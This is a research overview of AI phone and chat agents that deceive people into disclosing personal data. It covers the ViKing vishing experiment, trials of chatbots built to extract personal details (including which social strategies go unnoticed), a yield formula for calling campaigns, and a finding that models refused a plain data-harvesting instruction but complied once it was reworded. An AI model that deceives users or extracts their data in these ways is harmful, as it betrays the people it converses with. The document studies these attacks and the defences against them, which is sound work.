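# AI phone and chat agents as tools for gathering personal data at scale

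## How a machine gathers information by conversation

A conversational agent is software that holds a spoken or written conversation by itself. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to reply to what a person says or types. Restaurants use these agents to take bookings, and larger companies use them for customer support. The same software can call or message strangers, pose as a bank or an employer's help desk, and ask for personal data.

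Phishing and vishing predate AI agents. Phishing means deceiving someone by message into giving up information or access, and vishing is phishing by voice call. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists three ways of making such calls: dialling by hand, hiring a call centre, and sending robocalls, which play a recording. It also covers callback phishing, in which a message prompts the victim to call a phone number. A conversational agent does not fit neatly under any of the three calling methods. Like a recording, it can run in many copies at once, but it also adapts its questions to each answer, which until recently only a person could do.

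### What a conversation yields

Criminals can buy leaked databases of names, addresses and passwords, but each is only as current as the day somebody copied it and holds only the fields that one company chose to store. In a phone conversation, a person can say which bank they use now, who approves payments at their firm, and when that colleague is back from holiday. The caller can also follow up on an answer. Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, give a harmless example from an AI interviewer they tested on an American survey panel. When a respondent said only "liberal" to a question that offered "somewhat liberal" and "very liberal", the interviewer asked which.

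Other items do not exist until the call takes place. Companies send a one-time code to confirm a single login or payment, and it soon expires, so an old database cannot supply a working one. The caller can also record the victim's voice. MITRE ATT&CK's *Gather Victim Identity Information* lists direct elicitation as one way attackers collect answers to security questions and details of how a person's multi-factor login works.

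Databases and phone calls complement each other as sources of personal data. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, an experimental vishing system whose operator supplies a phone number, a profile of the target, a false identity and a goal. Leaked records can fill in the profile, and a caller posing as the target's bank is more convincing if it already knows a few facts about them.

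Some evidence suggests that people are fairly open with a machine that talks. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that some respondents may be more forthcoming by voice than on a web form. Leybzon and colleagues point to older research that found less biased answers to sensitive questions when no human interviewer took part. This evidence all comes from surveys and does not show how people treat a caller who lies about the purpose of the call.

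Callers seek answers for different purposes. Reconnaissance is gathering information about a person or organisation for use in a later fraud or intrusion. Data harvesting is collecting personal data from many people, whether or not the collector has planned a use for each record. In immediate theft, the caller takes money or access during the call or minutes after it.

A single call can combine theft, data harvesting and reconnaissance. In an invented example, an AI agent claiming to be from a bank's fraud team phones a bookkeeper at a building firm. While pretending to secure her account, it obtains her date of birth, her mother's maiden name, the name of the director who approves large payments, and the one-time code just sent to her phone. The theft happens while she is still talking, when the agent uses the code to get into her account. It also harvests her date of birth and mother's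 maiden name, adding them to a file with those of several thousand other people. The director's name is reconnaissance, since it will make a forged invoice more believable next month.

Security researchers make a similar distinction. MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing for Information* (2020) classes the practice as reconnaissance, whatever the attacker does next. Lee, Sul and colleagues (2026), in *Vishing-Tactics-Bench*, distinguish information gathering from financial exploitation within a call, and treat the first as both a harm in itself and a step towards the second. They labelled the scammer's lines in 5,645 Chinese scam calls. Information gathering occurred in 85.8% of the calls and a direct attempt to get money in only 6.4%. Of the calls that reached financial exploitation, about 36% did so without a request for information first. A language model wrote the calls, so these percentages describe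 the dataset, not the habits of real fraudsters. They still show why a defence that monitors only payments could miss most of what a caller takes.

### The parts of a phone agent

ViKing is a chain of four parts, as most phone agents were until recently. The telephone line places the call and carries sound in both directions. Speech recognition turns the other person's words into text and detects when they have stopped speaking. The language model composes the next reply from its instructions and the conversation so far, and speech synthesis turns that reply into sound. A small coordinating program passes data between the parts, and the cycle repeats until somebody hangs up. In ViKing the language model also ends the call, once it has the information or the person plainly will not cooperate.

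The chain's weakness is delay, because each part takes time and a silence after each remark reveals that the speaker is a machine. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore chose each component for speed as well as quality, and ViKing starts speaking a reply before the whole reply is ready.

Leybzon and colleagues had the same trouble with their AI interviewer, which in March 2025 stuttered, left long pauses, and sometimes waited for an answer while the respondent waited for a question. They fixed the faults and called the same panel again in April. The share of people who got past the introduction rose from 42% to 59%, and the share of that group who finished rose from 32% to 73%. The repairs don't account for all of the gain, because some April respondents got a shorter questionnaire and the calls came on weekdays instead of a weekend. On the long questionnaire alone, 57% finished.

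Newer speech models remove most of the chain. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes its voice models as full-duplex, meaning they take in sound and respond continuously, without waiting for the other speaker to finish. A half-duplex system carries speech in only one direction at a time, like a walkie-talkie. A system that merges the parts into one model can still be half-duplex. ByteDance's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) contrasts the company's April release with an earlier model that went straight from speech to speech but still took turns.

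OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers in September 2026 for uses including phone calls. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), the voice layer costs $0.05 a minute and can pass harder reasoning to a text model while the conversation continues. A phone agent built this way still uses a telephone line and may still use a language model behind the voice, but it no longer needs separate steps to recognize speech, produce a reply and synthesize the voice. This removes much of the pause that can reveal a machine.

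Block, the company behind the payment services Square and Cash App, went further in October 2026 with Dessa, a voice model trained on recordings of human conversation and no text at all. The News International's *Block's Dessa AI voice model learned to talk without text* (2026) reported it as a research preview. Dessa runs on a high-end laptop, and in the clips on Block's *Dessa* page it laughs in mid-sentence, finishes the other speaker's sentence and murmurs agreement. In its current form it would be an odd choice for harvesting personal data, because a fraudulent caller has to keep to one false identity and return to one question, and Block stresses that nobody steers Dessa in these clips and that the model determines its own words, voice and personality.

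*PersonaPlex* (2026) presents a full-duplex model that lets its operator set its role with a written instruction and its voice with a sample of speech. OpenAI monitors GPT-Live's conversations as they happen and can cut them off, but no AI company monitors a model running on the caller's own machine.

### Chat agents, recordings and call centres

A chat agent needs only a language model and a messaging account. Unlike a phone agent, it gets no voice recording, and it can reply more slowly. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) built an agent to pass as a human friend over a week of text messages. They had to slow its replies, because no person answers every message immediately. The agent also needed a running summary of earlier days, unlike an agent making a five-minute phone call, so that it could ask on Thursday about something the person had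 mentioned on Monday. Other chat agents wait for people to come to them. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan and Such (2025) studied chatbots that look like ordinary assistants and draw out personal details from the people who use them.

A recorded robocall is far cheaper to build than any AI agent, but far more limited. It can ask for a number and store the keys a person presses, but it cannot explain itself to someone who hesitates or detect an answer that makes no sense. People also readily abandon such calls. Leybzon and colleagues cite a comparison from 2000 in which 24% of respondents broke off a survey run by a recorded menu, versus 2% with a human caller.

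Human callers have none of these limits, but each can hold only one phone call at a time. Figueiredo and colleagues note that this is why vishing has spread less easily than phishing by message, despite its higher success rate. A person can hold more conversations by text, but still a limited number. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal groups force trafficked people to befriend strangers online and prepare them for fake investments. A worker there manages dozens of chats at once. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff only opened conversations and built trust, mostly from scripts. This work includes manual reconnaissance. One trafficked worker described having to collect "key information" in the first few conversations, including age, job, city, family background and daily schedule, which the team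 used to decide whether the person was worth more effort.

An agent could take over much of this work, but it is less clear whether it would save the criminals money. Insiders interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 said that trafficked labour still cost less than using a language model, and they reported no operation that had automated the whole trust-building stage. Both points may already be out of date. At OpenAI's September 2026 price, GPT-Live-1's voice layer costs $3 an hour, excluding the background model and phone charges. Criminals would also spend nothing on housing or guarding an agent.

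A human may be no better at this than an AI agent. At the end of the week of messages, Gressel and colleagues had both the agent and a human partner ask each of 22 participants to install a harmless app. 46% (about ten people) did as the agent asked, and 18% (about four) did as the human asked. However, the agent and the humans recommended different apps on different pretexts. The human partners were also university staff with only six hours of training, and a practised fraudster might have done as well as the agent.

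### The yield of a calling campaign

How much data a campaign brings in depends on a good deal more than how persuasive the caller is. A simple product sets out the steps:

**records obtained = calls placed × share answered × share who stay on the line × disclosure rate**

Each share is a fraction of only the people who completed the previous step. The disclosure rate is the share of people in a conversation who reveal the information sought. For a chat agent, messages sent and messages answered replace the first two terms.

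The numbers in the following table are invented.

| | Calls placed | Answered | Stay on the line | Disclose | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100 |
| Better script | 10,000 | 10% | 20% | 60% | 120 |
| More people answer | 10,000 | 15% | 20% | 50% | 150 |

Raising the disclosure rate among people who hear the script out from 50% to 60% adds 20 records, while raising the share of people who answer from 10% to 15% adds 50. The number of records is the product of the number of calls and these two rates, so it grows by a fifth in the first case and by half in the second. The disclosure rate also has less room to grow. It can at most double from 50%, whereas the answering rate could in principle grow tenfold, and the number of calls is limited only by money and what phone companies will tolerate. The same arithmetic helps defenders, because a phone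 network that halves the share of fraudulent calls people answer also halves the number of records collected, however good the script.

In a field experiment in March 2017, Tu, Doupé and colleagues sent ten versions of a recorded scam call to 3,000 work numbers at Arizona State University, whose staff did not know about the study (*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, 2019). The recording asked people to press 1 to continue and then to enter the last four digits of their US Social Security number. Most calls reached voicemail, but 256 people continued and 148 of them entered something. Depending on the version, 3% to 20% of those called continued.

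The versions differed mainly because the caller's claimed identity affected how many people continued, before anyone had asked them for a number. Seven versions claimed to come from the tax authority. Of the 2,100 people who got one of these, 98 continued (4.7%), and 61 of the 98 entered digits (62%). The other three claimed to come from the university itself. Of the 900 people who got one of these, 158 continued (17.6%), and 87 of the 158 entered digits (55%). The university versions therefore produced more than three times as many entries per call, although the share of continuers who entered digits was, if anything, a little lower. The familiar area code does not explain much of this, because one of the tax versions also displayed it and only 13 of 300 people continued.

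Not all of the entries are real data. Tu and colleagues logged only that a person had pressed a key, and 37 people said afterwards that they had not believed the call. That leaves 111 people, or 3.7% of those called, who may have given true digits.

In April 2025, Leybzon and colleagues had an AI interviewer call 104 members of a paid panel who had chosen to take surveys by phone. Of these, 70 picked up, 41 got past the introduction and 30 finished. Because the participants had opted in, the two-thirds answer rate is weak evidence of how often strangers would answer. The interviewer also told them at the outset that it was an AI, which a fraudulent caller would not disclose.

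Each experiment on AI agents measures only some of the four terms. Figueiredo and colleagues recruited 240 people who had agreed to take part, which largely determined in advance whether they would answer, so the main result concerns disclosure. Every participant in Zhan and Such's trial was also already talking with a chatbot when the measurement began. Multiplying either disclosure rate by the number of phone numbers on a list would overstate the yield many times over.

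## A trial of chatbots built to collect personal details

Zhan and Such recruited 600 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. To measure how much people reveal to a dishonest chatbot, the researchers needed participants who did not know it was dishonest, so they said only that the study concerned the experience of talking to a chatbot. They assigned each person at random to one of twelve chatbots. Participants chatted about any topic they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. At the end, the researchers told them the study's purpose and let them withdraw their data. The researchers excluded 60 people who failed attention checks, 30 who barely talked to their chatbot and 8 who gave the same answer throughout the questionnaire, which left 502 people, or 40 to 45 for each chatbot.

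Each of the twelve chatbots paired one of four strategies with one of three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models were a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 and the small Mistral 7B. All three refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal data, but complied without any retraining when the instruction was worded differently.

The benign chatbot chatted without any instruction to collect personal details. The direct one openly asked for them in every exchange. The user-benefit chatbot answered the person's question first and then asked for details, on the theory that people trade privacy for something useful. The reciprocal chatbot also answered questions and asked for details, but it added sympathy, short stories about other people's experiences, and assurances that it would not judge people or repeat what they said.

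A separate language model then searched the conversations for 103 categories of personal data, from names and ages to credit card numbers. To check the results, one of the researchers coded 60 conversations by hand and mostly agreed with the model. Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhan and Such used the counts to compare chatbots, not as exact totals.

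### What people disclosed

All three malicious versions collected more personal data than the benign one, which collected almost nothing from most people. The direct and user-benefit versions collected the most, with no significant difference between them, and the reciprocal version fell between those two and the benign one. The researchers had expected the user-benefit version to collect more than any other. The direct version may have done as well because it often behaved the same way. About 54% of the time, it answered the person's question before asking for anything, although nobody had told it to.

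King's College London's press statement *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) put the increase at "up to 12.5 times". That multiple is high largely because the benign chatbots collected close to nothing, so even a few extra facts produced a large ratio.

Participants most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, followed by gender, nationality and job title. They disclosed health conditions and income less often. They may have withheld these details, or the chatbots may seldom have asked for them, and it is impossible to tell which from the counts. Some participants also disclosed details about friends and relatives, who had not consented.

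Zhan and Such had planned to publish the conversations with names and addresses removed, and participants had consented, but the researchers decided this was unsafe because enough ordinary facts together can identify a person. In their made-up example, someone mentions the year of a doctorate, the year of a promotion, a popular online course and a recent move into industry. A LinkedIn search might be enough to find that person.

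The large Llama collected significantly more personal details than either small model. Mistral usually asked for them in the first two or three exchanges and then mostly just answered questions, which probably explains why it collected the least. The large Llama kept asking, sometimes for several things at once, and one participant asked why it had so many questions. People noticed that it asked for too much, but they rated it no riskier and no less trustworthy than the small models.

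### Which strategy worked best

The reciprocal version of the chatbot collected significantly fewer items of personal data than the other two malicious versions, even though all three asked for it about equally often. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes the social strategies, meaning the reciprocal chatbots, as the most effective, and the university's statement repeats this. That is wrong if effectiveness means the number of items collected, so the claim depends on whether the answers were true and whether people minded being asked.

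Participants who talked to the direct and user-benefit versions were more likely to say afterwards that they had given false or incomplete details. Some had done so openly in the conversation. One gave a first name and said it was made up for safety, another gave an age range, and another said only that they lived in a small city.

To test whether people were honest about having lied, the researchers sampled 70 participants who reported giving false data and 70 who reported giving true data, and compared their conversations with Prolific's records. Most conversations contained nothing to compare, because the records cover only basic facts such as age, gender, country and employment. Among participants whose claims the researchers could check, the records supported the self-reports of 40 of the 41 who said they had lied and 17 of the 20 who said they had told the truth.

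| Version | Personal data collected | Perceived privacy risk | Confirmed cases of false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Close to none | Low | 3 |
| Direct | Most | High | 16 |
| User-benefit | Most | High | 17 |
| Reciprocal | In between | Lower than direct and user-benefit | 4 |

The last column shows which groups the 40 confirmed liars were in, not the share of all participants who lied. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the gap between 4 cases and 16 or 17 is hard to explain by group size. The benign version's 3 cases are weaker evidence, because people told it so little that they had few chances to lie.

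The trial cannot show whether greater truthfulness makes up for collecting fewer items, because it checked truthfulness by person rather than by item. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct chatbot collects ten items from each person and a reciprocal one collects seven, all of them true. The reciprocal chatbot collects more true items only if fewer than seven of the direct chatbot's ten are true.

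The reciprocal version was best at going unnoticed. People trusted it about as much as the benign one and found its questions about as relevant. Signs of discomfort appeared in 33.6% of conversations with the direct version and 19% with the user-benefit version. One participant wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version, although a few people found its stories about others fake or unnecessary.

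The best strategy depends on what the collector wants. Someone compiling a long list of names and ages to sell may prefer the direct version and tolerate the errors. A fraudster who needs a mother's maiden name to get past a bank's security question would rather have one true answer than ten doubtful ones. Going unnoticed should also matter more outside a laboratory. Participants had a paid task to finish, whereas a member of the public who feels interrogated can close the window and disclose nothing more. The analysis also excluded the 30 people who hardly talked, so its results describe those who stayed.

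### Sympathy or relevance

It is less clear why the reciprocal version put people at ease, because it combined several behaviours that the trial did not test separately. Sympathy is the obvious explanation, but participants also praised the chatbot for staying on the subject. By contrast, when one person wanted advice about changing jobs, the user-benefit version asked for their name and age, and the person complained that questions about skills would have made more sense.

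Later work gives some support to relevance. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 American users who had felt that a chatbot showed empathy. Most did not believe that a chatbot could share their feelings or care about them, but they still told it more than they otherwise would have because it was helpful and seemed to understand their situation in depth. These are self-reported reasons from a small group chosen for having felt empathy, so they suggest a mechanism but don't prove it.

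*From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026) found that confiding in people can backfire for a robot. While working on a task with a human partner, the robot told stories about its supposed conversations with other people, much as the reciprocal chatbot did. Participants disclosed more when the robot directly prompted them, but not during the rest of the interaction, and they rated the talkative robot a less effective teammate. Some apparently did not regard the stories as real sharing. A chatbot may therefore do better by listening closely than by pretending to confide.

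### False answers as a defence

Lying to a chatbot that asks for personal details is a reasonable defence. A false birthday or maiden name won't help anyone get into an account, and a collector who can't tell true records from false ones has to trust all of them less. Many participants lied without being told to, some of them about facts that Prolific already held and the researchers could look up.

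False answers are a weak protection because people lied mainly when the questions bothered them. A chatbot that causes no discomfort gives them little reason to lie, which is why the reciprocal version received so few false answers. Vague answers also protect people less than they seem to, because language models can infer missing details from partial or slightly wrong ones.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a small study of students who used a tool that helped them mask sensitive details. Beforehand, all of them said they could protect themselves by leaving sensitive information out, but only one mentioned making it up. Afterward, all of them described ways to disguise the information, such as faking it or making it more general.

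### Compared with a web form

To test whether a chatbot collects personal details better than an ordinary web form, Zhan and Such gave a form to another 50 people. It promised a more personal chat in return for optional details, and had fourteen fields, such as age, city, income and religion, and a box for anything else. Twelve people (24%) entered something. Three filled in every field, and all three gave false information.

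The comparison chatbots were the user-benefit and reciprocal versions running on the large Llama model. The user-benefit version obtained some personal data from 39 of 40 people (97.5%), and the reciprocal version did so from 40 of 43 (93%).

These figures probably overstate a chatbot's advantage over a form. The researchers picked the two most successful of their nine malicious chatbots, and they recruited the form group separately instead of assigning people at random to a form or a chatbot. The form also had a button for continuing without giving any data. Most importantly, a chatbot user who mentions liking football while asking about something else has disclosed a hobby, whereas a form records only what people deliberately enter.

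The paper also reports that people answered 84% and 88% of the two chatbots' personal questions, and compares this with the 6% of people who completed the form. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the chatbot figures are shares of questions and the form figure is a share of people.

The difference in depth is more convincing. Participants left three short remarks in the form's open box, one of them about liking country music. A participant who asked the reciprocal chatbot for honeymoon advice gave details that no form would have asked for: when the couple met, when they would marry, and that the participant's mother still opposed the match.

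### How far the findings carry

Participants earned $4 for about twenty minutes, had all used chatbots before, and knew they were in a university study. They may have trusted the chatbot because they trusted the university. Zhan and Such reply that this trust applied equally to every group, so it cannot explain why the groups differed, and that people who trusted the researchers completely would have had no reason to lie. Both points are fair, but they support only the ranking of the strategies. The overall level of disclosure could be lower among people who come across a chatbot online.

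The trial may understate how much personal data newer models could collect, because Llama 3 and Mistral 7B are old and weak by the standards of late 2026. The largest of the three models tested collected the most. The researchers found their models' replies similar to GPT-4o's on invented conversations, but no participant talked to GPT-4o.

The chatbots also asked for personal information in general, in a single conversation, and none tried to obtain a particular secret such as a banking password or a one-time code. A high count of disclosed ages and hobbies is weak evidence of how many people would have disclosed a password or code.

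The closest follow-up, *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), addressed two of these limits. In the study, 84 people in China each held nine conversations with chatbots whose replies all came from GPT-4o. Some of the chatbots tried to obtain one type of information while appearing to help with study, work or everyday life. The most successful version adapted its approach to each person and obtained the target information in 73.3% of conversations.

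The paper's headline result is a 205.4% increase over a chatbot with the same hidden aim but no special strategy. This compares an average of 61.7% for all the strategies with 20.2% for the plain version. Elsewhere the paper gives 32.7% for the plain version, and even the best strategy, at 73.3%, is only a 124% increase over that. The strategies probably helped a good deal, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

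Zhang and colleagues also collected some of what they call authenticating information, which people use to prove who they are. Chatbots that sought it got some in 43.7% of conversations, while those with no particular target got none. This helps to explain why the earlier trial yielded mostly everyday facts, since people may seldom reveal sensitive details unless a chatbot steers towards them. One participant who wanted help planning exam revision gave a phone number. Another, whose chatbot sought a personal ID number, saw the danger and withheld it.

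Nobody checked whether the answers were true, although participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information. The 84 participants had an average age under 24, and 50 of them had a technical background. They did not detect the manipulation, and they rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy.

### Warnings and edits

Zhan and Such propose teaching users how sympathetic chatbots can exploit them, warning users about what they are sharing, and building software that stops sensitive details from leaving the user's device. They do not want to leave the burden on users, who have limited attention, and they call on the companies that host chatbots to audit those chatbots.

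Their caution about relying on warnings looks justified. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that flagged problems in their conversations, including requests for private information. After two weeks, nearly all of them said they were more aware of the risks, but their behaviour had not discernibly changed. The extension covered fourteen kinds of problem in everyday chatbot use, so the study did not directly test warnings against a chatbot built to harvest data.

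Specific suggestions may work better than general alerts. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) had a chatbot interview 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could freely edit the transcript before the researchers received it. Another could do the same but also got suggestions from an AI tool, such as blanking out a name or replacing an exact age with "young adult". The suggestions significantly reduced the identifying information. People who edited without them sometimes added new personal details.

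However, this method depends on an honest operator, because a malicious one already has the original message by the time the user starts editing. To help against the chatbots in the trial, the tool would have to run on the user's side and suggest edits before the user sends the message.

### Chatbot stores as a route to users

The researchers could send paid participants a link, but a criminal has to find victims. One way is through chatbot stores such as Poe, FlowGPT and OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish chatbots for others to use. OpenAI's store lists custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that follow their makers' instructions. A custom GPT can also send data to an outside service, so its maker could collect what people say.

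Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, examined 10,000 custom GPTs and found 1,568 that connected to outside services. Of these, 738 collected what users typed, which is often legitimate because a service needs to receive a question to answer it. Only eight collected personal data they did not need, such as email addresses. That figure is somewhat reassuring, but it is based on the GPTs' instructions and the data their outside services requested, so it could miss a chatbot that coaxes out details in ordinary conversation and passes them along as part of a user's message.

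Criminals have already exploited the reputation of OpenAI's site by hosting a malicious chatbot there, though they used it to spread malware rather than to collect data through conversation. *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a custom GPT called "Plus 5.6" that posed as an official model and sent visitors to a page that tricked them into installing malware. The attackers attracted people with Google advertisements, according to InternetUA's *Хакери ховають фейковий ChatGPT у рекламі Google і крадуть дані* (2026). The security company Huntress counted more than 40 infections in the wider campaign and tied two of them directly to custom GPTs. OpenAI removed the first fake on 25 September, and researchers found another two days later.

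OpenAI is now closing this route. Its help page *Creating and editing GPTs* says that personal accounts can no longer create or publish custom GPTs, although existing ones still work. For affected business customers, OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* sets the standard retirement date at 11 December 2026. ChatGPT also has a newer directory of apps, which OpenAI reviews before listing. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches app submissions and rolls out store in the new year* reports that these apps may request only essential user information. That rule is harder to enforce on a chatbot that asks natural follow-up questions than on a form with fixed fields. It also does not apply to other stores or to anyone who, like the researchers, runs a downloaded model on their own website.

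## An automated caller that asked for company secrets

ViKing, an automated phone caller built at the University of Lisbon, asked each person for one particular secret, whereas Zhan and Such's chatbots asked for personal details in general. *Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) reports how often ViKing succeeded with 240 people recruited on Prolific. The researchers could not ethically steal real data, so they invented a company and had participants play one of its employees.

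### A staged office

Each participant played the secretary of a fictitious firm called Innovatech Solutions and answered three phone calls. A web page in front of them listed public facts about the firm, such as its address, opening hours and annual revenue. It also listed sensitive information: the direct phone numbers of the chief executive and other staff, the secretary's username and password, and a made-up Social Security number for the secretary. Participants had agreed in general to join studies that use deception, but nobody told them that the callers were machines or that one would be dishonest.

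ViKing made all three calls, in random order and under a different identity each time. In one harmless call it posed as a courier with a package to deliver, and in the other as a business interested in a partnership. In the dishonest call it asked for one of three secrets. It claimed to be the head of a partner company to get the chief executive's number, IT support to get the password, or human resources to get the Social Security number.

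The researchers ran the experiment in four waves of 60 people, 20 for each secret, and gave each wave a stronger warning:

- The first group heard only that they should act as a secretary and be professional.
- The second also heard that secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers.
- The third got examples of such information, including direct phone numbers, Social Security numbers and passwords.
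- The fourth watched a different video, which said that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone and that employees had a duty to protect its information.

The researchers read the transcript of every dishonest call and counted the call as a success if the transcript contained the secret from the participant's page. The disclosure rate is therefore the share of people who gave the correct answer, and giving a wrong number counted as a failure.

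### Disclosure under each warning

ViKing obtained the secret from 124 of the 240 people (52%).

| Warning | Chief executive's number | Social Security number | Password | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| General | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| With examples | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| With news of past attacks | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |

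Of the 116 calls that failed, 61 ended in an outright refusal. In another 48, the participant put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or suggesting an email to the company's general address. This worked as well as refusing, and the participant did not have to decide whether the caller was lying. Four calls failed because of software faults, and only three people gave wrong details. Participants lied much more often in the chatbot trial, where the data was their own.

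Gender, education, profession and age made no significant difference to disclosure. Only two participants were over 65, though, so the result is weak evidence about older people.

Successful calls averaged 92 seconds, compared with 109 for all the dishonest calls. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice the deception. But the outcome is at least as likely to have determined the length, since ViKing hung up once it had the secret and a reluctant person takes longer to deal with.

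### What the warnings achieved

The disclosure rate fell by 43 percentage points between the weakest and the strongest warning. The 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the paper's counts, is about 27 to 59 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole decline. The effects of the separate steps are much less certain. The general warning lowered disclosure by 18 points (interval 2 to 35), and the examples lowered it by another 20 (2 to 38). The news of past attacks lowered it by only 5 and may have had no effect, since the interval runs from a 12-point rise to a 22-point fall.

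Most of the second drop in disclosure came from one secret, the chief executive's direct phone number. The number of people who gave it away fell from 17 to 8 once the instructions named direct phone numbers as sensitive, while disclosure of the other two secrets barely changed. The general warning had already reduced disclosure of passwords and Social Security numbers, which most people know to be sensitive. With 20 people per group, this is only suggestive, but a company that tells staff to protect "sensitive information" should probably also tell them what that includes.

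The researchers ran the waves one after another and recruited new people for each, rather than assigning people to the warnings at random, so part of the difference could come from who happened to sign up. The warnings also led some participants in the later waves to refuse even public financial details to the harmless caller who asked about a partnership. The researchers did not count these refusals, which in a real company would include turning away customers.

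Participants heard the warnings shortly before the calls, whereas an employee may have had security training months ago. In *Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, Bullée, Montoya and colleagues tested the effect of delay on 48 academic staff at the University of Twente, who did not know about the experiment. Students phoned them, claimed their computers were sending spam, and asked them to download and run a program. Among staff who had received no warning, 12 of 26 complied (46%). Among those called one week after receiving a leaflet and a printed reminder, 1 of 11 complied (9%), compared with 6 of 11 (55%) among those called after two weeks.

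Those groups are tiny, and the researchers counted anyone who could not remember the leaflet as unwarned, which weakens the comparison. The University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) reports a smaller effect from Bullée's later dissertation. In that work, 17% of people who had received information installed the software, against 40% of those who had not. The article also reports that the benefit faded and that Bullée recommends repeating the message.

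Harris, Derakhshan and Carlsson, in *A Study of Targeted Telephone Scams Involving Live Attackers*, found no such fading over a longer period. They told 186 students at the University of California, Irvine, to expect a scam call within three months. The disclosure rate was 30% among those called after one to two months and 32% among those called after two to three. However, the students may have forgotten most of the warning in the first month, before the calls began.

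### Invented secrets and real ones

Participants in the ViKing experiment had nothing to lose. The password opened no account, and they were being paid for a task that seemed to consist of helping callers. One participant gave out the chief executive's direct number, then said afterwards that their real employer, an IT company, never does this, and added, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing."

This is a particular problem for the first group, whose warning did not mention secrecy. A secretary who gives a business partner the boss's number may be doing their job, so the 77% partly reflects how people understood their role.

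Figueiredo and colleagues reply that they described the tasks objectively, encouraged professional behaviour and stressed confidentiality as an ordinary business would. They accept that role-play may still have biased participants and that their rates do not transfer directly to real victims, but they argue that a significant trend under controlled conditions suggests the effect can occur elsewhere. Their argument reasonably supports the trend's direction, as do the Twente experiments, but it is weaker support for the trend's size because people in a role-play have little reason beyond their instructions to withhold anything.

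Earlier research found that role-play makes people less careful. For *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007), Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 customers of one bank to bank online while increasingly obvious signs suggested that the connection was unsafe. Some used their own accounts, and others played a character with a test account. When a full-page security warning replaced the password page, 22 of 35 role-players (63%) still entered the password, compared with 8 of 22 people using their own accounts (36%). Telling some of the role-players that their character worried about security did not make them more careful.

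Even the 36% may be too high. Patrick, in *Commentary on new usable security research*, argues that Schechter and colleagues neglected the psychology of taking part in research, and that their results overestimate how often people behave insecurely in real life. The same criticism applies to the ViKing study, whose participants also knew they were being studied.

The gap looks even wider when callers ask for real secrets by phone. Harris and colleagues had human callers claim to be from university offices, call from a real campus number and ask each student for one real piece of information. Only 1 of 58 students gave a Social Security number (2%), whereas 8 of 20 people in ViKing's most strongly warned group gave the invented one (40%). The students were far more willing to share less sensitive information: 33 of 44 gave an email address (75%) and 17 of 33 gave a postal address (52%). Under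 the strongest warning, ViKing's role-players disclosed all three secrets at similar rates, from 30% to 40%.

Other differences between the two experiments probably explain part of the gap. The students knew a fake scam call was coming. Their callers had to follow a script and recorded a failure whenever a student's questions forced them far from it, while ViKing could improvise. Human resources also has a more believable reason to ask for a Social Security number than a university's IT office.

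People who don't suspect a call may disclose more. In the recorded calls by Tu and colleagues, up to 43% of the unsuspecting staff who chose to continue may have entered their real digits, though only the last four.

ViKing's results are probably a better guide to how employees treat their employer's information than to how people protect their own. An employee who gives out the chief executive's phone number loses little personally, whether the office is real or invented. The Twente staff were doing their real jobs, and nearly half of those who had not been warned ran a stranger's program.

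### A caller that sounded like a machine

Before learning that the callers were automated, 46% of participants rated them mostly or highly credible. Afterwards, 63% said the experience was as good as or better than a typical phone conversation with a person. The paper's introduction gives 68% as the share who found the calls realistic, but elsewhere the paper uses that figure for the share who rated the caller's credibility as neutral or better.

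Although many found the calls realistic, 82% said they had suspected an AI immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflated this figure, because they had just learned that the caller was an AI. If the figure is accurate, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed a secret had suspected early on that they were talking to a machine. Honest companies also use automated callers, so recognising an artificial voice does not necessarily make people suspect fraud.

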